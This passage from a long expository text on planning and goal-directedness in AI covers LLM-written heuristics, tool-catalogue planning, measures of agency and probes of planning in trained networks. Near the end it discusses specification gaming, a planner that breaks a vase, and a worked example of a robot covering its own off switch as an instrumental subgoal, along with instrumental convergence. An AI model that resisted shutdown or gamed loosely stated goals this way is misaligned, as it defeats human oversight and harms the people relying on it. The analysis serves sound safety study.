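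A heuristic is *direct* for a problem if, whenever the agent reaches a state by moves that each lower the estimate, either that state meets the goal or another move lowers the estimate again. Hill climbing then never returns to the same state, because the estimate keeps falling. There are finitely many states, so it must reach the goal.

To test a heuristic, a program follows every such path of falling estimates on a training problem. If a path stops short of the goal, the program sends the language model the state where it stopped, along with the estimates for that state and the states that could come next. The language model writes a new heuristic, and the test starts again. Researchers in program synthesis call this method *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. Sussman's HACKER also repaired programs after particular failures, but its debugging knowledge was about blocks and goals,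 whereas the language model can rewrite the Python code in any way.

One of the repairs concerns the deadlock that Gupta and Nau identified. A is on B, C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. The first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, subtracted one if the arm was holding a block, and added two for each deadlock it found. It recognised this deadlock only once the arm was holding a block:

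| State | First heuristic | Repaired heuristic | Actual steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| After lifting either A or C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both possible moves raised the first estimate, so hill climbing couldn't start. The repaired heuristic identifies which blocks are in each other's way and includes the deadlock in its estimate from the beginning.

Pereira and colleagues tested their method with Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten kinds of problem, with 90 test problems of each kind and a limit of five minutes per problem. They compared it with the earlier method of writing 25 heuristics and keeping the best, using the same language model for both.

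| Heuristic | Kind of search | Solved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired until direct | Hill climbing | 623.3 (average of three runs) |
| Best of 25 | Best-first search | 573 |
| Best of 25 | Hill climbing | 430 |
| FF | Best-first search | 298 |
| FF | Hill climbing | 30 |

The repair method needed an average of 3.4 heuristics per kind of problem instead of 25. Its results also depended on the type of feedback. When the feedback included only the training problem that the heuristic had failed to solve and the number of states the search had examined, the resulting heuristics solved 412.3 problems by hill climbing. The repair method did worse in the blocks world, where its heuristics solved an average of 77.3 of the 90 problems by hill climbing, while the best of 25 heuristics solved all 90.

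Pereira and colleagues also report that testing the heuristics took about 11 minutes of computing time for each kind of problem instead of 206.25 hours, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. But 206.25 hours is exactly how long 25 heuristics would take on 99 problems if every run used its full five minutes, so it is probably an upper limit and the real reduction is probably smaller.

They consider their heuristics direct on virtually all test problems because hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 attempts. About 1,870 attempts reached the goal, but roughly 830 ran out of time and might have got stuck later, so they are weaker evidence. The test on training problems has a similar gap, since it accepts a heuristic if it finds no mistake within 30 seconds. Directness is therefore a real specification, but the checking program only tests it on examples and doesn't prove it for every problem.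 As with the earlier heuristics, a mistake can prevent hill climbing from finding a plan but can't make it return a wrong one.

### A catalogue of tools as a list of actions

Many language models now act through *tools*, programs they can call to look something up or change something. A catalogue describes each tool in ordinary language and lists the inputs it needs. Usually the model picks one call at a time and deals with problems as they come up.

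*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) turns the catalogue into a planning problem instead. In its system, CGAP, an ordinary program makes each tool into an action, with the tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as the add list. The program matches outputs to inputs by name, so a tool that returns a latitude can supply a tool that requires one.

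Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The relevant actions are:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a city | A city name is available | Coordinates are available |
| Work out a date | A day is available | A date is available |
| Get forecast 1, 2 or 3 | Coordinates and a date are available | Request 1, 2 or 3 is complete |

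The language model writes only the goal, which is to complete all three requests. The planner doesn't have the coordinates of Paris before the lookup, so its facts record only that some coordinates are available, not their values. These facts are a simple form of the knowledge preconditions discussed earlier. They let the planner include a lookup before its result is known, as Green's robot could plan to ask for directions.

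The planner returns a plan with five actions, consisting of one lookup, one date and three forecasts. The plan is too short because its only lookup provides the coordinates of Paris, not those of Nice. While carrying out the plan, a language model detects what is missing and proposes a lookup for Nice and a second date. A checking program accepts these additions only if the rest of the plan remains valid. With both additions, the system makes seven calls.

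The checking program also tests the preconditions before every call. The language model can't make up an input, because it has to point to a place in the conversation or in an earlier tool's output where the program can find the value and copy or convert it. After the tool has run, another call to a language model compares the result with the request, for example to check whether the forecast is for the right city. This check can be wrong, and it can't undo what the tool has already done, such as cancelling the wrong order.

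Shrestha and colleagues tested CGAP on four sets of tasks. ComplexFuncBench consists of travel requests, BFCL of varied conversations that need several calls, and τ²-bench retail of customer requests to a shop. Scores on these three are percentages of tasks solved. ToolSandbox consists of conversations in which some tools work only with the right device settings, and its scores measure how closely each conversation matches the required steps. The plain agent used the same language model and tools without a planner.

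| Test | gpt-oss-20b, plain agent | gpt-oss-20b, CGAP | GPT-5 mini, plain agent | GPT-5 mini, CGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
| BFCL | 34.0 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 47.4 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 73.7 |

With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as much text as the plain agent. Extra computation explains only a small part of the gain, because a plain agent allowed a similar amount of text to check its own work improved by only 3 to 6 points.

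The classical planner contributes less when the language model is stronger. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the planner with a language model that had to write the same kind of plan, and kept the rest of the system. With gpt-oss-20b, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points. With GPT-5 mini, they fell by at most 4.8 points, and only the difference on ToolSandbox was statistically significant. GPT-5 mini was not among the strongest models available in 2026.

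Delete lists matter only where one call can undo a condition that another call needs. A simpler planner that ignores them did about as well as the full search on most tasks, but scored 8.9 points lower on the ToolSandbox tasks that depend on device settings. For instance, sending a message requires mobile service, so a call that switches the service off has to delete the fact that it is on. The catalogue doesn't contain such rules, so people had to write them by hand. When the plain agent received the same rules as notes, its score on these tasks rose from 62.8 to 79.6, still well below CGAP's 98.4.

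If the search examines every reachable state and finds no plan, no sequence of calls that CGAP allows can complete the request. A plain agent can't guarantee this, but CGAP's guarantee holds only for the catalogue as the program has translated it. If two tools use different names for the same thing, the program may miss the connection, and CGAP may report that a feasible request is impossible.

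## When a system counts as reasoning from ends to means

Anyone who reads CGAP's code can find the planner in it. A language model that writes a correct plan is harder to classify. It may have worked the plan out from the goal, or it may have put together pieces of plans from its training text. Its code doesn't settle the question, because nobody wrote the procedure it follows. AI safety researchers want to distinguish these cases because a system that reasons from ends to means may find means that nobody showed it. They have proposed several criteria, which disagree even about very simple systems. Four such systems make the differences clear:

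- A *thermostat* switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off above.
- A *table of plans* covers the three-block world. It stores a shortest plan from each of the 22 states to each of the 22 states, which makes 484 entries.
- A *compiled controller* has a rule for every state that gives the next move towards one goal, the tower of A on B on C. As in Kaelbling's compiled programs, the goal is no longer a separate item.
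- A *planner* receives a starting state, a goal and the action descriptions, and searches for a shortest plan each time.

If the task is to build that tower, the last three make the same moves, as long as they choose the same plan when several are equally short.

### Behaviour that a goal predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we take the *intentional stance* when we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. For example, we can predict a chess computer's move by working out the best one, without considering its electronics. For Dennett, a system has goals if this is a reliable and useful way to predict its behaviour, so even a thermostat has goals in a modest sense.

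MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Entropy is a measure of randomness. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function U that the system might be pursuing.
2. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies cover every level of competence and assume as little else as possible about the system.
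3. Use each of these policies to predict the system's decisions, and keep the one that predicts them best.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

For a system with policy π, this gives

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

π′ stands for the policies from step 2 and D for the system's decisions. Pa_D is the information available at a decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior.

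In the example that MacDermott and colleagues use, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 |
| 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 |
| Always | 0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, since the utility function predicts both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when behaviour is worse than chance. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal that it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so ten such choices could give a score of 6.9. Comparing the scores of systems that face problems of different sizes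 is therefore misleading.

If the system's goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The choice of class matters because, without restrictions, any predictable behaviour perfectly fits some utility function, such as one that rewards the system for doing exactly what it does.

MEG depends only on what a system does in the situations under study, so the table of plans, the compiled controller and the planner get the same score for building the tower. A good thermostat scores highly for keeping a room at 20 degrees. Dennett's view implies these results, but they make MEG unsuitable for finding out whether a system derived its plan or just stored it.

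### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would still be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to argue that observing behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent.

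They also have a mouse. It stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right, but there is ice. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. From these numbers we can work out what the mouse should do, and how this would change if the world were different:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | If it chooses right |
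|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the mouse starts choosing left after either change, its choice depends on where its movements lead. The test works only if the mouse can learn about the change before it chooses, for instance by playing many rounds under the new conditions. Kenton and colleagues represent the rules that govern the cheese, the ice and the mouse's choice as separate variables in a causal model. Their algorithm uses the results of such experiments to infer which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for.

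In the blocks world, suppose engineers fit the arm with a stronger gripper that can lift a block with another block on top. A is on B, C is on the table, and the goal is still A on B on C. The old gripper needs six steps, but the new one needs only two because it can lift B and A together and put them on C. A planner finds the shorter plan once someone corrects its description of picking up a block. The lookup table still gives the six-step plan, and the compiled controller still makes those six moves. Likewise, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold.

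By this definition, only the planner is an agent, unless we treat the process that made a system as part of it. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They also count the process that trains a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, which stays the same whatever effects its actions have. They consider this an insight rather than a defect, since simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

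The later paper, which shares an author (MacDermott) with the earlier one, names two drawbacks of the earlier approach: a person has to label which variables are rules and which are ordinary events, and the answer is only yes or no. A system could also pass the test without deriving anything. If someone added 484 plans for the stronger gripper to the table, and a switch to indicate which gripper is in use, the table would adapt to this change as quickly as the planner does. To rule out stored plans, an experimenter has to try more changes than anyone could have prepared for.

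*Discovering Agents* lists several other definitions. Alex Flint defines an "optimising system" as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment. Richard Ngo's definition is much more demanding, requiring self-awareness, planning, concern for consequences, scale, coherence and flexibility. None of the four simple systems, including the planner, comes close to meeting it.

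### Searching for what scores well

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They contrast this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

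Only the planner meets this criterion. The compiler that produced the controller also searched, but it finished before the controller made its first move. The table searches its entries for the right starting state and goal, but it doesn't rank plans by how good they are.

The definition is easy to apply to a planner whose code we can read. It is harder to apply to the blocks-world strategy of first putting every block on the table. A program that follows this strategy receives a goal and returns a correct plan for it, with any number of blocks, yet it never considers an alternative. Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimiser. I would hesitate to say—

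given how well it copes with new goals—that it does no means-end reasoning at all. But most of that reasoning happened when somebody worked out the strategy, and the program would not discover what the stronger gripper makes possible.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever may press because it expects and wants the food, or because pressing has become a habit in that cage. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished the two explanations in 1981 by changing how much the rats wanted the food.

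Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one earned by pressing a lever and the other free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, so that it came to dislike that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. They had never experienced pressing followed by a food they disliked, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

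In 1982 Adams found that rats that had earned about 100 rewards pressed the lever less once they disliked the food, but rats that had earned about 500 kept pressing. The usual interpretation is that long practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. This effect is harder to show in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people's actions habitual.

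The equivalent for an artificial system is to change its goal and see whether its behaviour changes at once, without new training or programming. If nobody wants the tower any more, the compiled controller builds it anyway. The planner stops as soon as it receives another goal, and so does the table of plans, because both take the goal as an input. Even the thermostat adapts when someone turns the dial. The results differ from those of the other criteria:

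| System | A goal predicts its behaviour | It adapts when its actions work differently | It searches for what scores well | It adapts when the goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Yes, within the range of the dial |
| Table of plans | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the goals it covers |
| Compiled controller | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planner | Yes | Yes, with a corrected description | Yes | Yes |

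So passing the devaluation test doesn't show that a system plans. Reinforcement learning offers a less artificial example than the table. For each action, a system can store a prediction of how often it will later be in each situation, called a *successor representation*. To evaluate an action, the system multiplies these predictions by each situation's current value. If the cheese loses its value, the system immediately stops heading for it, without working through a sequence of steps. But if someone blocks the corridor to the cheese, the stored predictions are wrong until new experience corrects them. Ida Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people, too, adjust better to changes in rewards than to changes in which situations lead where.

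Means-end reasoning takes a goal, a set of capabilities and a world model, so a sensible test is to vary each independently, across many combinations, and check whether the plan changes as it should. A system that passes may still have stored every answer, but this becomes less plausible as the number of combinations grows.

### A world model in the choice between two goals

Neither a compiled controller nor the table needs a world model while it runs. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how the world works, even if it was trained only to respond well.

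They make these assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probability P of reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s never changes.
- The agent can always observe the state.

A simple goal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and picks its actions without randomness.

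The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.5, the agent must succeed at least 30 per cent of the time. The theorem states that anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

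|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1.

The proof shows how to obtain the estimate. Suppose a robot arm sometimes drops the block it is trying to lift, and we want to know how often it succeeds. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can flash a green light and then succeed in at most k out of ten attempts, or flash a red light and then succeed in more than k. The lights only show which alternative the agent has chosen, and any two actions would do. If the true probability of success is 0.7, the best choices are:

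| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The agent switches to green at k = 7, so we estimate the probability as 0.7. It would also switch at 7 if the true probability were 0.68, so ten attempts give only a rough estimate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the less likely alternative when the two are fairly close, so it might switch anywhere from 6 to 8.

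Each attempt adds two simple goals, and the light adds one, so ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21. For a true probability of 0.7, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Failure rate | Depth 21 (10 attempts) | Depth 2,001 (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that performs only a tenth as well as possible must encode fairly accurate probabilities if it can perform that well at great depth. Rare events are an exception because an error of 0.01 is small for an event with probability 0.7 but large for one with probability 0.001. An imperfect agent may therefore know very little about them.

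The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind can reveal nothing about how large any transition probability is. If the agent chooses one action over another to reach a state immediately, this shows at most that the chosen action is at least as likely to work, which would be true even if both actions always worked or neither ever did. The longer goals reveal more because the agent has to compare the chances of different numbers of successes.

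Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. *Inverse reinforcement learning* derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and its goals. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the estimated world models, but the estimates were still good on average when the agents did well on average.

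### Why the model need not be used for planning

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. In the arm example, a note that reads "red up to 6, green from 7" contains everything the agent knows about the probability. Someone else may have done the calculation, and the agent can follow the note without predicting anything.

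After flashing the light, the agent still has to make ten attempts at lifting the block, but Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that this requires no planning. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make every attempt and has as good a chance of success as any other agent. Only the first decision matters, so a short table for each transition, combined with random movement, would be enough for all the goals that the proof uses. Cifuentes suggests that the result might no longer hold if agents also had to be quick.

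Cifuentes uses the random agent to extend the theorem to environments that an agent can't fully observe. Oddly, the extended theorem implies that an agent must encode how states are connected even if they all look alike to it. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

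The paper also covers agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could choose between red and green by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes needs competence only at goals with two alternative sequences, and the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n. The original theorem assumes competence at all goals of depth n, and their number grows doubly exponentially with n.

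Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. An agent that buys things online may understand the checkout page very well and the rest of the site badly. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Their proof concerns agents whose next action depends only on the goal and the current state. This restriction is severe, because such an agent can't take one action in a state and a different action when it returns there. But the worry is reasonable for other agents too. If an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to get through some step, and a goal requires that step 100 times, its chance of success is only about 37 per cent of the best agent's. It may therefore be impossible to improve the estimate by giving the same agent ever deeper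 goals.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. For a failure rate δ below 0.5, their bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The paper presents its error bound as tighter than the earlier one from Richens and colleagues. If n counts attempts, as it does in the paper's algorithm, this is true for short goals but not for long ones. With a true probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the new bound gives a maximum error of 0.08 for ten attempts, compared with 0.15 from the earlier one. For 1,000 attempts, the new bound gives 0.027 and the earlier one 0.015, because the second term of the new bound doesn't shrink as n grows. The algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore test an agent's knowledge of something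 we already know, but can't be used to learn about the world from the agent.

An agent may need only a partial world model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents which achieve a range of goals stated in language must have a model of the actions that could serve those goals. In simulated or real tabletop tasks of this kind, a robot doesn't need to predict the results of most actions it could take. Khetarpal and colleagues report that searching with partial models involved fewer options and produced more reward than searching with full models.

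### Plans inside trained networks

To find out whether a network uses a model to plan, researchers have to look inside it. They often use a *probe*, a simple program trained to predict a particular fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it, so researchers also change the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

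In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. Nobody had given it a planner or trained it to predict the next state of the game. For each square of the board, the researchers used probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They could read both from the part of the network's activity that corresponds to that square. Together, the directions for all the squares form a plan.

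Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. When they altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan, the network usually took it. They also made the player stand still for the first few steps of a level. The plan decoded by the probes became more accurate during these steps, although the board had not changed. The network appeared to extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to change a path that turned out to be blocked.

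In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues examined how a Sokoban network of the same type does this. They report that groups of units stand for moves in particular directions. A unit's activity shows both that a move is part of a plan and how promising the plan is. Certain connections extend a path by one square. This requires information about what each move does, so the connections act as a small world model. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger activity survives. Unlike an ordinary planner, the network has no single representation of the whole state and deals with each box separately.

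This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by internal search. But the network would probably fail the devaluation test, because its input is the board and the reward only affected its training. If pushing boxes onto the targets became worthless, the network would keep doing it until someone retrained it. It searches for means to an end that it can't change, so it combines properties of the planner and the compiled controller.

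Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network takes a future move into account when it chooses the present one, but their experiments don't show that it searches by comparing several lines and picking the best. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), they ran the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its usual search procedure, on puzzles that a weaker network couldn't solve. They altered each position slightly so that a different move was best, then copied the resulting activity into the network's run on the original position, one square at a time. Copying the activity for the square where the player's next move would end, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. A probe could also predict that later move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network identified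 a single best line of play.

Language models can choose the end of a sentence before they write the beginning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Normally the second line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it ended in "green". In each case, the earlier words of the line led naturally to the new ending.

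This is means-end reasoning in structure, on a small scale. The model selects an end, the rhyme, and then selects the words before it to lead to it. Changing the end changes the means at once, much as in the devaluation test. But the plan covers only one line of verse, and a model that does this may not work backwards from a goal in other tasks. The experiment also used a 2024 model, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what current models can do.

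### Stored habits and planning in one system

Results like these make it doubtful that a whole system either plans or doesn't. In the unfinished online dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, two alignment researchers discuss a range of systems. A program at one end repeats a memorised sequence of actions, while one at the other end chooses every action on the spot by working backwards from its goal. Systems in between memorise more abstract patterns, which they can use in situations that resemble their training less closely.

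One of them, Matt, argues that a system can fall at different points on this range for different tasks. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect. It might also understand very well how to do something without ever considering it as a means to its current goal. He therefore distinguishes a system that pursues one fixed goal in every context from one that can pursue goals competently but whose goals, if any, depend on the context. In his view, high capability requires only the second kind.

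The other participant doubts that this separation would last in a system that can do original research. Research constantly requires noticing missing knowledge, getting it, and using it in the plan. A system that has learned to do this in thousands of contexts would probably also retrieve facts from another part of its own memory, just as it would look them up in a library.

Matt replies that learning often makes a system more capable by storing more, not by making it search more. A chess program that has learned to judge positions very well beats one that judges them by a few crude rules, even if both search in the same way. The better program behaves more like an ideal pursuer of checkmate, but it does no more planning. The other participant answers that we should judge a system by whether it stays on course when completely new obstacles appear. If a combination of stored habits achieves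 this, we should treat the system as a planner, however untidy it is inside.

At the time, he thought that language models mostly lacked this ability, and cited their tendency to give the standard answer to a riddle even after someone had altered it to make it easy. The planning results described earlier weaken that evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many problems with random names as with the original names. But new names are only a mild obstacle, because the actions still work the same way.

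Matt and the other researcher disagree about how far such an ability would spread. The other researcher claims that any novel six-month research project contains more than ten steps that differ more from the training data than many unwanted strategies do, so a system that can manage those steps should also be able to find those strategies. He admits that "different" isn't well defined, and that the measure would have to reflect how the training algorithm generalises. Matt doesn't have a refutation and wants more time to think about the argument.

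## Loosely stated goals and means nobody asked for

Sometimes an agent needs very little ability to find a plan that nobody wants. An ordinary planner returns such a plan whenever the stated goal allows it and every acceptable plan is longer.

### A correct plan that breaks a vase

A robot stands in a hall, holding a parcel, and its goal is to have the parcel in the study. There is a vase in the doorway between the two rooms. The robot can also go through the kitchen, but the floor there is still wet from mopping and its wheels would leave marks. It has three ways to deliver the parcel:

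| Plan | Actions | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drive through the doorway, put the parcel down | 2 | The vase breaks |
| Drive to the kitchen, drive to the study, put the parcel down | 3 | The kitchen floor gets dirty |
| Put the parcel down, lift the vase onto a shelf, pick the parcel up, drive through the doorway, put the parcel down | 5 | The vase is on the shelf |

All three plans are correct, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan returns the first one. Its world model is correct here, whereas the misprint in Wooldridge's slides made the model wrong. The description of driving through the doorway deletes Intact(vase), but the planner doesn't use that fact. Goal regression gives "the robot is in the study, holding the parcel" and then "the robot is in the hall, holding the parcel", and the deletion conflicts with neither.

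If a goal doesn't mention a fact, a plan that achieves the goal may change that fact in any way. The same problem occurs in program synthesis. If the specification for a sorting program asks for a list in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns the empty list meets the specification.

Systems that learn from reward also exploit such gaps. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) cites a system that engineers trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of part of the red brick, so the system learned to turn the brick instead of stacking it.

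### Three ways to protect the vase

The designer can add Intact(vase) as a condition to maintain. The planner then sends the robot through the kitchen. If the designer also requires a clean floor, the planner returns the five-step plan. If the designer requires everything except the robot and the parcel to stay unchanged, no plan exists. The planner can check such conditions with little computation, but somebody has to think of each one before the robot acts, and an unnecessary one may rule out a good plan.

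A designer who can't list everything that matters can penalise change in general. Suppose a plan gets 1 penalty point for each action and 10 for each thing in the house that it leaves changed. The three plans get 12, 13 and 15 points, so the planner still breaks the vase. Penalising only changes that the robot can't reverse helps. If the robot can mop the floor and take the vase down again but can't mend it, the totals are 12, 3 and 5, and the planner no longer breaks the vase. More refined penalties, such as one that Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, measure how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve other goals.

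Somebody still has to choose the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 10, breaking the vase again scores best, while a very large penalty could stop the robot from boiling an egg. Somebody also has to choose what the planner compares the outcome with. A robot that has to leave the house as it found it has a reason to stop a person from eating the last apple. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the robot avoids this, but the planner then has to predict what people would have done.

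The robot can also ask the person whether it may break the vase, then whether it may dirty the floor, then whether it may move the vase. The person would refuse the first two requests and allow the third, which permits the longest plan. Of the three remedies, only asking reveals what the person wants, but it takes up their time, and they have to be available and understand the questions. In 2018 Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh studied how a robot could reduce this burden by choosing a few useful questions and leaving everything else alone.

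None of these remedies helps if the robot's world model doesn't include the vase. They also assume that somebody states the goal formally, and Thorstad doubts that future systems will receive their goals that way. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

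A language model that can predict what people usually object to could add "don't break the vase" when it translates a request into a formal goal. But its answer in a conversation shows only that it can recognise a bad means when someone points it out, and it may still miss one in a plan with hundreds of steps.

### Why a planner would cover an off switch

Some unwanted steps are useful for many goals. Suppose every action of the robot has the precondition Powered. Goal regression then requires Powered to hold before every step of every plan. If nothing in the model can make Powered false, the planner never has to add steps to keep it true.

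Now leave the vase and the kitchen aside, and suppose a person by the study door switches off any robot that passes, unless a cover hides the switch. The robot has a cover that it can put on. Driving past with the switch uncovered deletes Powered, and driving past with it covered does not. For the goal of having the parcel in the study, regression gives:

| Action | What must hold before it |
|---|---|
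| (the goal itself) | Parcel in the study |
| Put the parcel down | Robot in the study, holding the parcel, Powered |
| Drive past the person | Robot in the hall, holding the parcel, switch covered, Powered |
| Cover the switch | Robot in the hall, holding the parcel, Powered |

The robot needs power to put the parcel down, so it must cover the switch before driving past. If the goal is instead to water the plants in the study or close the window there, the last action of the plan changes, but the robot still covers the switch first. Although nobody gave the robot a goal about itself, a covered switch is now an *instrumental subgoal*, a condition that the planner pursues only because it helps to achieve something else.

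The plan doesn't always include covering the switch. If the goal is only for the robot to be in the study, it doesn't matter whether the person switches it off on the way in. If the model omits the person, the planner has no reason to use the cover. The planner also leaves the switch uncovered if it receives the task in two parts, first "go to the study" and later "put the parcel down", because the first part doesn't require power after the drive.

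A robot that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to leave its off switch uncovered. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that doesn't know whether a person would want its next action. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the person switches it off exactly when the action would be bad, the expected value is 0.6, so the robot does best to wait. This advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain of what the person wants and shrinks if the person often makes mistakes.

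### From one robot to most goals

According to Gallow's summary in *Instrumental Divergence*, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the much more general claim that we should expect a superintelligent agent to want to survive, preserve its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we know nothing about what it ultimately wants. Bostrom combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. If both claims are true, making an agent more intelligent doesn't make its goals any safer, and many different goals lead it towards the same dangerous means.

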